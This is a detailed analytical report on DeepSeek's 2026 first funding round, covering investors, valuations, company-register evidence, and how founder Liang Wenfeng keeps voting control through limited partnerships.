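Some coverage treated the Big Fund as the reason for the jump in May. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* said that the strategic logic of the deal had "changed substantially". But the price held after the Big Fund disappeared from the list, so it can't have depended much on that fund's money, though state support could well have reassured other buyers.

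The higher valuation in turn made a much larger round possible. If DeepSeek had raised $7.4 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $10 billion, the new shares would have made up about 43 percent of the company (7.4 ÷ 17.4). At the June valuation, the same sum bought only 12.5 to 14.3 percent, and because Liang was supplying two fifths of it, outsiders would get no more than about 8.6 percent. On 6 May, a Financial Times source had said that Liang might raise more for computing capacity now that the valuation was so much higher.

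crossingriver reported in *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round* that Tencent would pay 6 billion yuan for about 2 percent of DeepSeek. By June, Tencent was paying 10 billion yuan for 2.5 to 2.9 percent, about a seventh of the 20 percent stake Bloomberg had linked it to in April.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba's absence is the hardest to explain, partly because of an old denial. Chinese articles about the round mention that Alibaba had rejected reports of its interest in DeepSeek, but the denial that can be dated is from 7 February 2025, fourteen months before the talks began. According to Reuters' *Alibaba exec says reports that it plans to invest in DeepSeek are untrue* (2025), Alibaba vice president Yan Qiao responded to rumours of a $1 billion investment by writing on WeChat that the story was "fake news". National Business Daily also mentions a quick denial but gives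 no date, so it may mean the same one.

A denial from 2025 is weak evidence of what Alibaba wanted in 2026. The Information had four sources in April for Alibaba's talks with DeepSeek, and TMTPost still named Alibaba as a main participant a month later. Alibaba probably considered investing, then either withdrew or failed to agree on terms with Liang.

Alibaba had less to gain from investing than some of the other companies. A state-sector investor told National Business Daily that Alibaba has its own Qwen models, whereas Tencent, JD.com and NetEase could use DeepSeek to strengthen their AI plans. This argument applies better to JD.com and NetEase than to Tencent, which also develops large models. Alibaba could also profit from DeepSeek without owning any of it, because it sells cloud computing and DeepSeek needs a great deal of computing power.

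ByteDance does not appear as a bidder in the reports from these weeks. Liang's condition that investors not recruit his staff would have been awkward for a company that had already hired Guo Daya. ByteDance may have wanted shares and been unable to get them, or it may have preferred to spend the money on its own models.

### Foreign investors and the American rules

In mid-April, a private-market investor with money from the Middle East told National Business Daily that it was in contact with DeepSeek about the round. No Middle Eastern investor appeared on the list of 3 June.

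Foreign money could also have entered indirectly, through a Chinese fund whose own investors were abroad. Liang's team insisted on checking the true identities of the limited partners behind every participating fund, so that shares would not end up with unknown owners. TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) attributes this to one person familiar with the deal. The checks did not in themselves bar foreign investors, but they would let DeepSeek turn them away.

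The Chinese government was growing stricter about American money in particular. In late April the country's top economic planning body told Moonshot, ByteDance and another developer, StepFun, not to accept American capital without its permission, Lazarus reported. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots, prompted the order. Lazarus does not name DeepSeek among the recipients, but Liang almost certainly knew about the order.

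American investors faced limits at home too. The Financial Express' *DeepSeek raising funds at $10b valuation* (2026) says The Information had noted in its first report that some US venture capitalists might hesitate to back a Chinese start-up. The American rules on AI are narrower than Lazarus's description of them as a ban, since January 2025, on investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. The US Treasury's rules forbid Americans to buy shares in a Chinese developer if its systems are meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or if it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological data). Investors must report permitted investments to the Treasury if the developer trains a model with more than 10²³ operations. The rules also cover Americans who invest through a foreign fund that they know is likely to buy such shares,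 with some exceptions.

DeepSeek was very close to the main limit. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training as six times the number of parameters a model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. For V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well inside the range where Americans could invest if they reported it. For V4-Pro it gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is 3 percent below the limit. The estimate leaves out the later stages of training and part of the attention computation, which could easily bring the total up to the limit.

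An American fund would therefore have struggled to show that the purchase was legal, especially because Liang wanted the money partly to train much larger models. The same rules did not generally apply to a Middle Eastern fund without American owners or managers, so if DeepSeek kept such a fund out, the reason came from the Chinese side.

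## The closing in mid-June: who paid, and how it is known

DeepSeek closed its first round less than two weeks after Reuters published its list of expected investors. The Information first reported the closing late on 15 June in California (16 June in China) and put the total at more than 50 billion yuan. That evening two Chinese outlets, STAR Market Daily and 36Kr, published lists of what each investor had reportedly paid. The list below is 36Kr's, as reprinted in 新浪网's *Deepseek首轮融资，梁文锋或出资约200亿元* (2026).

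| Investor | What it is | Reported sum, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's founder | about 20 |
| Tencent | internet group | about 10 |
| CATL group | the battery maker and Puquan Capital, an investment firm linked to it | about 5 |
| NetEase | games and internet company | about 3 |
| JD.com | online retailer | about 3 |
| Monolith | investment firm | about 3 |
| IDG Capital | investment firm | about 3 |
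| Loyal Valley Capital | investment firm | about 1.5 |
| Shixiang | investment firm | about 1.5 |
| National AI fund | state fund | about 0.98 |
| **Total** | | **about 51** |

The sums for Liang, Tencent and CATL match the plans in Reuters' *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round* (2026). Loyal Valley and Shixiang are new. There were nine outside investors, counting CATL and Puquan as one.

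Without the national AI fund, the contributions add up to exactly 50 billion yuan, which may be why some reports give the total as 50 billion ($7.4 billion) and others as 51 billion ($7.5 billion). The STAR Market Daily report, *DeepSeek首轮融资或落地 梁文锋个人出资约200亿元* (徐 and 敖, 2026), omits the fund.

### How much came from outsiders

Liang supplied 20 billion yuan, 39 percent of the total, and outside investors supplied the other 31 billion, or roughly $4.6 billion. Headlines that put outside funding at $7.4 billion overstate it by almost $3 billion. For example, The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* opens with $7.4 billion raised in an "external funding round" and mentions Liang's contribution only further down.

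The larger figure is the right one for judging how many chips DeepSeek can buy, because it can spend Liang's money as easily as Tencent's. The smaller figure is better for judging how much confidence others had in the company, since Liang already owns most of it and his investment is weak evidence of what anyone else would pay.

The Information called the round a record in its headline, and a DoNews column called it the largest single financing of a Chinese AI company. The outside money alone would probably have set that record. Moonshot's round of early 2024, reported at about $1 billion, was exceptionally large for a Chinese language-model developer at the time, and DeepSeek's outside investors put in more than four times as much. In *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, Jiang and Chen put the stock-market value of MiniMax, a listed Chinese competitor, at $17.7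 billion. DeepSeek's whole round was equal to about two fifths of that. DeepSeek broke its own record with its second round in the autumn.

Some of the nine outside investors were also investing money they had raised from others. Monolith set up a fund for this purpose on 25 May. *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) identifies five investment funds with state backing among its partners, including funds backed by Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanghai and Suzhou. Together the five held about 21 percent of Monolith's fund, or some 610 million yuan of its 2.9 billion. That is almost two thirds of what the national AI fund paid, so counting only the national AI fund understates the state's part in the round. Still, the five funds' share and the national AI fund's investment together make up only about 5 percent of the outside money.

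Three companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges also bought in this way. Korrun, which makes luggage, put 40 million yuan into Monolith's fund, and the food-supplement maker By-Health put in 130 million. The medical-device maker Andon Health invested 750 million through Shixiang's fund, half of the 1.5 billion yuan reported for Shixiang. Their stakes were small, but listed companies must notify their shareholders of such investments, and these notices later became some of the best evidence about the round.

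### The evidence in June

For the first month, the list of investors depended on anonymous sources. The Information had two sources with direct knowledge of the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify the report or reach DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Jiang and Chen had their own source for the closing, who put the total at around 50 billion yuan.

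36Kr and STAR Market Daily both attributed their figures to investment institutions. The two lists agree on every sum that appears in both, but they may not be independent, because firms that took part in the deal, or tried to, could all have seen the same document. 36Kr wrote only that Liang "may" have contributed about 20 billion, and STAR Market Daily wrote only that the round "may" have been settled.

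叶 asked Tencent, JD.com, NetEase, CATL and IDG on 16 June to confirm the reports, and none of them replied. DeepSeek made no announcement.

Tianyancha, a commercial service that compiles information on Chinese companies, added an entry dated 15 June for a DeepSeek Series A round of about 51 billion yuan. Tianyancha is best known for republishing official records, but when 叶 checked the government's company register three days later, DeepSeek's shareholders had not changed. The entry gave the same total and valuation as 36Kr's list. Tianyancha most likely took them from the press, so the entry is probably not independent confirmation of the round.

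A DoNews column of 18 June wrongly named the Big Fund as the most important investor and explained why a chip fund would want a stake in a language-model developer. A DoNews news item of 16 June had correctly named the national AI fund, but rounded its contribution up to 1 billion yuan.

### The records of mid-July

Much better evidence came on 15 July, when DeepSeek's entry in the company register changed to show two new shareholders. The national AI fund held about 0.28 percent, and Chengli, a limited partnership founded in May, held about 8.52 percent. 敖 (2026), in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*, looked up Chengli's partners and found all the other outside investors from the June list, some under the names of subsidiaries.

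The register also gives each partner's percentage of Chengli, so the reported sums can be checked. If the June list was right, Chengli received 30 billion yuan, and Tencent's 10 billion should have bought a one-third stake.

| Investor | Share of Chengli expected from the June list | Share in the July records |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 33.3% | over 33% |
| CATL group | 16.7% | 16.7% (CATL 11.7%, Puquan about 5%) |
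| NetEase | 10% | about 10% |
| JD.com | 10% | about 10% |
| IDG Capital | 10% | about 10% |
| Monolith | 10% | 9.7% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 5% | about 5% |
| Shixiang | 5% | about 5% |

The figures match very closely. The only visible difference is Monolith's, because its fund had raised 2.9 billion yuan and 36Kr had rounded that to 3 billion.

Korrun wrote in a notice to the Shenzhen stock exchange that Monolith's fund had put all of its 2.9 billion yuan into Chengli. With that one payment known, the others can be calculated from the percentages, which alone don't show how much anyone paid. If 2.9 billion yuan bought 9.7 percent, all of Chengli cost 2.9 ÷ 0.097, or 29.9 billion yuan. Tencent's third then comes to about 10 billion and the CATL group's 16.7 percent to 5 billion, as reported.

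This calculation assumes that all the partners paid the same price. Andon Health's investment suggests that they did, at least roughly. Shanghai Securities News' *DeepSeek估值到底多少？* (2026) reports that Andon's 750 million yuan bought about 0.21 percent of DeepSeek. Shixiang's fund reportedly paid 1.5 billion yuan for 5 percent of Chengli's 8.52 percent stake, or 0.43 percent of DeepSeek. Andon thus supplied half of the fund's money and got about half of its stake in DeepSeek.

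The national AI fund is not a partner in Chengli. The register lists its stake in DeepSeek as 0.28 percent. Chengli's investors paid about 3.5 billion yuan for each percent, and at that price the fund's stake would cost 0.98 billion, the sum 36Kr gave. But the register rounds the stake, so DoNews' figure of 1 billion is also possible.

Korrun's notices also help to date the deal. Monolith told its investors on 17 June, the day after news of the closing, that its fund had collected all their money. By 15 July that money was in Chengli. So "closing" in mid-June probably meant that the investors had agreed on their allocations, but at least some of the payments were still to come.

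A week after the register changed, a person close to DeepSeek confirmed to Shanghai Securities News that the round was complete, but DeepSeek still did not publish the amounts. On 19 November, Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) still attributed the amounts Tencent and CATL invested in the first round to market information, although much better evidence was available by then.

### Liang's 20 billion yuan

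None of this confirms Liang's contribution. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cited Korrun's disclosure for the whole 50 billion yuan, but 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026) reports figures from that disclosure only for Monolith's fund and Korrun's part in it. The only evidence for the 20 billion yuan attributed to Liang still comes from unnamed sources in June.

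Those sources agree that the money was Liang's own. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) described it as his own funds, and Jiang and Chen wrote that it came "out of his own pocket". But reporters may not have distinguished carefully between Liang and his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The Information wrote that Liang's personal wealth had been DeepSeek's only funding until then, while most other accounts say the funding came from High-Flyer.

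Liang's 55 percent share of High-Flyer's reported profits of 5 billion yuan a year would take more than seven years to add up to 20 billion. He therefore more likely used capital he already had, perhaps invested in High-Flyer's own funds, or borrowed the money. The estimates of High-Flyer's assets are too rough to show whether anyone withdrew 20 billion yuan in the spring.

Liang's place on lists of the rich doesn't show that he had cash for the round either. In October the Hurun Research Institute put his fortune at 280 billion yuan, the seventh largest in China, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). But most of that is probably his stake in DeepSeek. The DoNews column that called the round a record gives his combined stake before outsiders invested as 84.29 percent. Their new shares would have reduced it to about 77 percent, worth some 270 billion yuan at the price they paid.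 He could not have used that stake to fund the round unless he borrowed against it.

Another puzzle is that the July records show no new shares for Liang, although 20 billion yuan at the outsiders' price should have bought him about 0.94 million yuan of registered capital. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan to 16.4475 million. Chengli's 8.52 percent of the new total is about 1.40 million, and the national AI fund's 0.28 percent is about 0.05 million, which together account for the entire increase. Liang's direct stake fell from 34 percent to 31.01 percent through dilution alone.

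He does not seem to have invested through Chengli, since the outside investors hold almost 100 percent of it. He did not get the shares later in the year either. DeepSeek's next capital increase was in November, and nearly all of it went to Chengyan, the partnership for the second round.

Perhaps Liang had promised the money but not yet paid it, or had paid it without taking shares in return. In the second case, he would in effect have given the outside investors almost 9 percent of his 20 billion.

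Another possibility is that Liang had received his shares before the round closed. Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* that DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million yuan to 15 million in late April, and that Liang took all of the new capital. Liu put the injection at 5 million yuan, but that is only the registered amount, and Liang may have paid much more. If he paid the 20 billion yuan for those shares, the price valued the company at 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. That roughly fits the valuation of at least $10 billion that DeepSeek was seeking from outsiders that month.

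This explanation is an inference from the register that no one involved has confirmed. If it is right, Liang paid less than a fifth as much per share as Tencent and the others did a few weeks later.

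## How Liang kept control

After the first round, Liang had a right to about 82 percent of any gain from DeepSeek and controlled more than 99 percent of its votes. He had bought new shares in April, before any outsider invested. In July nearly all the outsiders' shares went to Chengli, a limited partnership whose general partner he owns.

### DeepSeek's owners before April

Until April 2026 DeepSeek had registered capital of 10 million yuan and two shareholders. Liang held 1 percent in his own name, and a limited partnership called Ningbo Chengen held the other 99 percent. According to *DeepSeek*, a 2025 profile by the research firm Exovera, Liang held 50.1 percent of Chengen, another partnership called Rouzhao held 49.8 percent, and a small company called Chengpu held 0.1 percent.

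Liang is also the largest owner of Rouzhao and Chengpu. Exovera lists 68.21 percent for each, which appears to be his share because it produces the total that reporters usually give for him. He owned 50.1 percent of Chengen directly and another 34 percent through Rouzhao and Chengpu (68.21 percent of their 49.9 percent), or about 84.14 percent in all. His own 1 percent of DeepSeek plus his share of Chengen's 99 percent comes to 84.3 percent.

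In October, *梁文锋带飞同学* (冯, 2026) named three High-Flyer veterans who held about 9.5 percent of DeepSeek through Rouzhao: Li Huan, Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe. All three studied at Zhejiang University, as Liang did. Their stake nearly equals the part of Chengen that Liang doesn't own, so DeepSeek's researchers apparently had no sizeable stake there. Any staff options would not appear in the company register until staff exercised them.

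These percentages describe who shares in the gains, but a general partner votes all the shares its partnership holds. Chengpu is probably Chengen's general partner, because it manages Rouzhao and general partners often hold a token stake like its 0.1 percent. If so, Liang decides how Chengen votes, and the three colleagues have no more say in DeepSeek than the outside investors do. This is consistent with DoNews, which put Liang's voting power at close to 100 percent.

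### April: 34 percent in Liang's own name

On 27 April DeepSeek raised its registered capital to 15 million yuan, and Liang subscribed for the whole increase. His direct holding rose from 0.1 million yuan to 5.1 million, or 34 percent of the total. Chengen's holding stayed at 9.9 million yuan, which was now 66 percent. The Information had reported the fundraising talks ten days earlier, although DoNews wrote that Liang made the change before the fundraising became public.

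Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* gave Liang's effective ownership after the increase as 84.3 percent, and later articles repeated the figure, but it dates from before the increase. Afterward, Liang held 34 percent directly and owned 84.14 percent of Chengen, which held the other 66 percent, so his effective ownership was about 89.5 percent. The estimate that he held about 77 percent after the outsiders invested is also too low, because it starts from the old figure.

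Liang's stake is most likely 34% because that gives him a veto, as the DIGITIMES headline *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* suggests. Under China's Company Law, a limited company needs two thirds of the votes to change its articles of association, raise or reduce its capital, merge or dissolve. Anyone with more than a third can therefore block these decisions, and 34% is the smallest whole percentage above a third.

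Liang hardly needed a veto while he controlled Chengen. But other people also hold stakes in Chengen and probably in its general partner, and a dispute or an inheritance could one day complicate his control of them. His control of shares in his own name doesn't depend on anyone else. That would explain why he bought them directly rather than through Chengen, though this is a guess at his motive.

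The April increase diluted Liang's three colleagues, whose combined share fell from 15.7 percent to 10.5 percent, but not the outsiders, who had not yet invested. At the price outsiders paid that summer, the difference was worth roughly 17 billion yuan, minus whatever Liang's payment for the new shares added to the company's value. The colleagues may well have agreed, or Liang may be holding some of the new shares for staff. But if Liang casts Chengen's votes, he didn't need their agreement.

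### July: the outsiders become partners

The outside investors were still not on the register ten days after the reported closing. On 26 June, DoNews' *DeepSeek公司今年4月增资* listed only Chengen and Liang as shareholders, with registered capital of 15 million yuan. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) dates the next change to 14 July, when Chengli and the national AI fund, which invested directly, were added as shareholders.

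| | Before April | After April | After July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered capital, million yuan | 10 | 15 | 16.45 |
| Held by Liang directly | 1% | 34% | 31.0% |
| Held by Chengen | 99% | 66% | 60.2% |
| Held by Chengli | – | – | 8.5% |
| Held by the national AI fund | – | – | 0.3% |
| Liang's economic share | 84.3% | 89.5% | 81.7% |
| His three colleagues' economic share | 15.7% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
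| Votes Liang controls | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The last three rows are calculations that assume Liang's share of Chengen stayed the same and that he directs its votes. A later figure supports the first assumption. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his total economic share in November at 67.42 percent. 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026) reports that he held 25.60 percent directly at that time and Chengen held 49.70 percent. These figures agree only if he owned 84.1 percent of Chengen, the same share as in January 2025.

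Yicai reported that Liang owns 99 percent of Chengce, the company that is Chengli's general partner. Chengce casts the votes for Chengli's 8.52 percent of DeepSeek, and Liang controls Chengce. Tencent owns about a third of Chengli, which entitles it to the gain on about 2.8 percent of DeepSeek but not to the votes.

A general partner needs to put almost no money into its partnership. The clearest example is Chengyan, the second-round partnership, which Chengce also manages. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reported that Chengce held 83.33 percent of Chengyan when the partnership's registered contributions totaled 6,000 yuan, and 0.0001 percent after the investors joined. Chengce thus contributed 5,000 yuan, or about $700, and votes a 17 percent stake in DeepSeek.

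Liang could have been general partner himself, but he would then have been liable without limit for the partnership's debts. With Chengce, a company, as general partner, that liability normally stops at the company. Chengce would also remain general partner if Liang died, whereas his death could force the investors to find a replacement if he held the position himself.

The July dilution also reduced Liang's direct stake to 31.0 percent, below the one-third he needs to veto major decisions alone. With Chengli's votes he has 39.5 percent, enough to block a major decision even without Chengen's votes.

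### Did Liang need the partnership?

Liang would still have controlled the vote in July if all the outsiders had bought shares directly. They would have had 8.8 percent of the votes, against 91.2 percent for Liang and Chengen.

Liang also did not need to invest 20 billion yuan of his own to keep control of DeepSeek, although Jiang and Chen wrote that leading the round would ensure that he still steered the company. If outsiders had supplied all 51 billion yuan at the price they paid, they would have owned about 14 percent, and Liang and Chengen would have kept the other 86 percent. Liang's money may have reassured investors or let him admit fewer of them.

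The partnership keeps outsiders from having a shareholder's legal rights, which even an owner of 1 percent can use. It also protects Liang against later dilution. By November his economic share had fallen to 67.42 percent, but he still controlled about 99.6 percent of the votes. Without the two partnerships, he and Chengen would have had 75.3 percent of the votes. Another capital increase proportional to November's would reduce that to about 62 percent, below the two thirds needed to change the company's articles. Liang would then need the partnerships' votes to make such changes alone.

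### The investors' terms

The register confirms who manages Chengli. Its partnership agreement is private, and what is known of the other terms comes from press reports.

The five-year lock-up forbids private sales as well as sales on a stock exchange, according to DoNews. If it runs from the registration in July 2026, the investors cannot sell until July 2031, and no report mentions an exception for an earlier stock market listing.

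In return, the investors get financial information and priority in later rounds, according to *DeepSeek Completes First External Funding Round, Raising $7.4 Billion*, a short news summary. The evidence for priority is fairly good. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) cites a person close to the second round who said that investment firms from the first round could claim their allocation ahead of others, and Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang all invested again. The right to information is harder to judge, because 杨 also reported that participants in the second round received little material about DeepSeek.

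Priority is valuable because limited partners have no legal right to buy new shares. The Company Law gives that right to a limited company's existing shareholders, in proportion to their holdings, unless they all agree otherwise. Here the shareholder is Chengli, and Chengce would decide whether to use the right.

DeepSeek checked who was behind each investing fund and was willing to turn people away. 杨 describes a would-be investor in the second round whom several fund managers wanted as a client. They submitted the name to DeepSeek, which rejected it. The checks would also help with a listing in China, where since 2021 the securities regulator has required applicants to disclose who really owns their shares.

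Investors had little room to bargain. Some asked through their fund managers for better conditions in the second round, and 杨's source said they were almost always told that the terms were not negotiable. One state-owned investor refused on principle to invest through a partnership and did not take part. This suggests the structure had a drawback for DeepSeek, though a small one because investors wanted more shares than were available.

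### What the law leaves to a limited partner

China's Partnership Enterprise Law does not allow limited partners to manage the partnership or act for it. Article 68 lists things they may do without breaking that rule. They can help decide whether a general partner joins or leaves, advise on the business and help choose the auditor. They can obtain the partnership's audited accounts, and inspect its books where their own interests are at stake. They can sue a partner who harms those interests, and can sue to enforce the partnership's rights if the general partner neglects to do so.

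A direct shareholder can read a company's financial reports and the minutes of its shareholder meetings, and can ask to inspect its books. If a controlling shareholder abuses his position and seriously harms the company or other shareholders, they can demand that the company buy them out at a reasonable price. But most of these rights apply to Chengli, not to DeepSeek, which greatly reduces their value. Chengli seems to exist only to hold DeepSeek shares, so its books probably contain little that Tencent doesn't already know, and DeepSeek's would be more interesting. Chengce would also have to make any demands to Chengli on the investors' behalf, and Liang controls Chengli.

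A limited partner could try to get around Chengce through the courts. If someone damaged DeepSeek, Chengli could sue as a shareholder, and if Chengce did nothing, the limited partner could ask a court to let it act for Chengli. That might work in a case of plain theft, but it would hardly help an investor who thinks DeepSeek charges too little or spends too much on research.

The partners can also expel a general partner for misconduct or for causing losses deliberately or through gross negligence, but the law requires all the other partners to agree. Tencent, CATL, NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms would have to act together and then find a new general partner, because a partnership with only limited partners has to dissolve. Even then, they would gain only 8.5 percent of the company's votes, while Liang and Chengen have 91 percent.

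The agreement may grant the investors more than the law does, such as a veto over particular transactions. No report mentions one.

### What did Liang's 20 billion yuan buy?

The outside investors took all the shares issued in July, leaving none for Liang's 20 billion yuan. On 4 December, DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026) listed only three capital increases that year, in April, July and November. Chengyan and the national AI fund took all the new capital in November. If Liang received any shares for that money, they must be the ones he subscribed for in April.

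If the April shares were bought for 20 billion yuan, that price would value the whole company at nearly $9 billion, close to the $10 billion valuation DeepSeek first sought. This is the main evidence that the money paid for those shares.

The size of the April increase, however, suggests that Liang chose the percentage or a round number instead of calculating how many shares 20 billion yuan would buy. When a company sells shares at a negotiated price, the registered amount is usually not a round number, because it comes from dividing the money by the price. The increases in July and November were 1,447,496 and 3,471,211 yuan. The April increase was exactly 5 million yuan, which is also exactly the amount needed to raise Liang's stake from 1 percent to 34 percent.

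The timing is also awkward. In mid-April DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million from other investors. Liang would have had to invest 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion), ten times that minimum, five weeks before his contribution was first reported. By the day of the April registration, investors were also discussing a valuation of more than $20 billion, twice the valuation at which the price looks natural.

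Liang may instead have put money into DeepSeek through Chengen, but his share of Chengen was the same in November as in early 2025, so he gained no extra stake there. He could also have lent DeepSeek the money, which requires no new shares. But a loan has to be repaid, so the company would have raised 31 billion yuan of capital, not 51 billion. Or he may have promised the money but not yet paid all of it. DeepSeek did not need it urgently. According to the leaked transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang doubted that the company could spend even 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026.

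The best explanation is that Liang took the April shares cheaply to secure his position, then agreed to contribute 20 billion yuan as the round grew, without asking for more shares. That contribution would in effect have been late payment for the April shares. This is an inference from dates and round numbers, and no one involved has confirmed any of it. DeepSeek's audited accounts, which it would have to publish to list on a stock exchange, would show whether the money arrived and in what form.

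### Why investors might want Liang in charge

Liang runs DeepSeek in a way that gives up income most shareholders would want. At a meeting in May, he told the investors that he sets prices so that a server earns back its cost in about ten months, and that doubling the price would hardly change demand, so revenue would nearly double. He also said that employees had cheered in the company's group chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter of its previous level. An investor with a vote would have good reason to ask for the higher price.

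The low price also supports DeepSeek's policy of publishing its models. Anyone may run a published model and sell access to it, but Liang thinks other companies cannot match DeepSeek's costs. He reckons that recovering the cost of a server in ten months amounts to a sixfold return, which is consistent with a server that lasts five years. He says outside operators cannot make money by undercutting DeepSeek at that margin, but could if the return were a hundredfold. Shareholders who pushed for much higher prices would therefore also give DeepSeek a reason to stop publishing its models.

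Liang turns down other business as well. DeepSeek did not spend heavily to keep the users it gained in early 2025, and it does not plan to make a video generator, which he called a good business that has little to do with the path to AGI. He wants assigned work to take up no more than half of his researchers' time, and he thinks a full turn to commercial work is still far away. These choices might prove wrong, but a research company can only find out if it can keep to them for several years.

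Investors with small stakes can interfere with such plans even when they cannot win a vote. Chinese venture investors often require a company or its founder to buy back their shares if the company has not listed by a certain date. A founder who has signed such a clause must either prepare a listing or find the money, whatever the state of the research. No report mentions such a clause in DeepSeek's first round. The lock-up also gives investors less reason to press for quick results, because they cannot sell after a good quarter.

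The investors knew what they were buying. Liang told them that he had chosen investors whose interests were close to DeepSeek's and who were least hostile to it, and several of them came back for the second round on similar terms. Their willingness to invest is good evidence that they found the terms acceptable at the price, but weaker evidence that the terms are wise, since investors competing for scarce shares will tolerate a lot.

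### The risks of relying on one man

The structure protects Liang's freedom to decide, but it does not commit him to open models or long-term research, although the case for it rests on both. In the transcript, he says that DeepSeek runs on a shared vision that nobody has written down and that each employee may understand differently. If he decided next year to keep the best model secret, neither the investors nor the developers who use DeepSeek's models could stop him. He has already reversed one firm policy by taking outside money.

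DeepSeek's formal offices were a weak check on Liang in early 2025. Exovera's profile lists Pei Tian as executive director and general manager and Wang Miaojun as the only supervisor, and it mentions no board. A supervisor's job in a Chinese company is to oversee the director, but Wang also headed compliance at a High-Flyer fund company, and Liang controlled both of Wang's employers. Pei was still DeepSeek's legal representative in June 2026.

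This matters most where Liang's interests differ from the investors'. He controls both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, which have shared chips and each have other owners. If DeepSeek paid High-Flyer too much for computing power, part of its investors' money would go to Liang and High-Flyer's other owners. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the limited partners cannot vote on such a contract and may not see it. Chinese law provides some protection, because a controlling shareholder who actually runs a company owes it the same duties of loyalty and care as a director.

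Liang told the investors that he seeks consensus among employees and can only push through what they already support. This is his own account, but it is probably partly true. He called the stability of the team the company's one essential interest, and researchers with offers from ByteDance can leave if they dislike DeepSeek's direction. That gives them more influence than Tencent has. But their influence covers research and working conditions, and they have little reason to check a contract with High-Flyer or the price of a share issue.

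Succession is a more serious weakness. Liang has rarely appeared in public since a televised meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025, and a senior researcher, Chen Deli, has become the company's public face, as Digital Today reported in April 2026. That role does not give Chen Liang's votes. Under Chinese law, an owner's heirs inherit his place in a limited company unless its articles provide otherwise. By default, Liang's heirs would receive his shares in both DeepSeek and Chengce, and through Chengce they would control the outside investors' votes. Liang is in his early forties, so this may be a distant problem, but if it arises during the five-year lock-up, the investors cannot leave.

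DeepSeek's limited partners cannot vote against Liang or sell until the lock-up ends, though shareholders who distrust a founder can normally do either. The lock-up is probably the more serious restriction, because a vote with 8.8 percent of the shares would have changed nothing, while a sale would have recovered at least some money.

### Founder control at Meta and Anthropic

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with a much smaller ownership stake than Liang has in DeepSeek. In 2025 he owned about 13 percent of Meta but had about 61 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Liang's share of the votes is much closer to his economic share, so he bears more of the losses from his own mistakes. But Meta's shareholders can sell on any trading day, and American law requires the company to publish its accounts and its dealings with Zuckerberg.

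Anthropic also took large sums from investors who got no votes. Court filings reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of the company without voting rights or a board seat. But in 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust gained, in stages, the power to elect a majority of the directors, so the founders did not keep final control. The trustees could use that power to replace directors who neglected the company's stated mission, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. Nobody has reported a comparable body at DeepSeek, where Liang could remove the executive director himself.

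## The national AI fund's direct voting stake

The national AI fund was the only outside investor in the first round to get votes. It paid about 0.98 billion yuan, which was about 2 percent of the round, or 3 percent of the outsiders' money. The company register lists the fund under its own name with 0.28 percent of DeepSeek. All the other outsiders invested through Chengli, where Liang controls the votes. Bloomberg's sources also said the fund had voting rights and Tencent and JD.com had none, according to *Sources*, Techmeme's short summary of Bloomberg's article.

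### Where the fund's money comes from

The authorities approved the fund on 17 January 2025, with registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan, or about $8.2 billion (The Standard, *60b yuan AI giant up and running*). The industry and finance ministries set it up jointly (Ma and Tan, 2025, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*). It has a life of 13 years. Zhang Jianhua, a ministry official, said its aim was to "invest early, invest small, and invest in cutting-edge areas" (zhangxinyue, 2025, *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support*). It can invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and Zhang singled out robots as a priority (Cao, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*).

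The fund is itself a limited partnership. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) names two partners, the third phase of the Big Fund and a Shanghai firm, Guozhi. The Big Fund is the only limited partner and committed 60 billion yuan. Guozhi, a state-backed company that manages the fund, must therefore be the general partner and have contributed the remaining 60 million yuan, or 0.1 percent of the fund. Guozhi votes the fund's DeepSeek shares with almost none of its own money in them, much as Liang's company Chengce does for Chengli.

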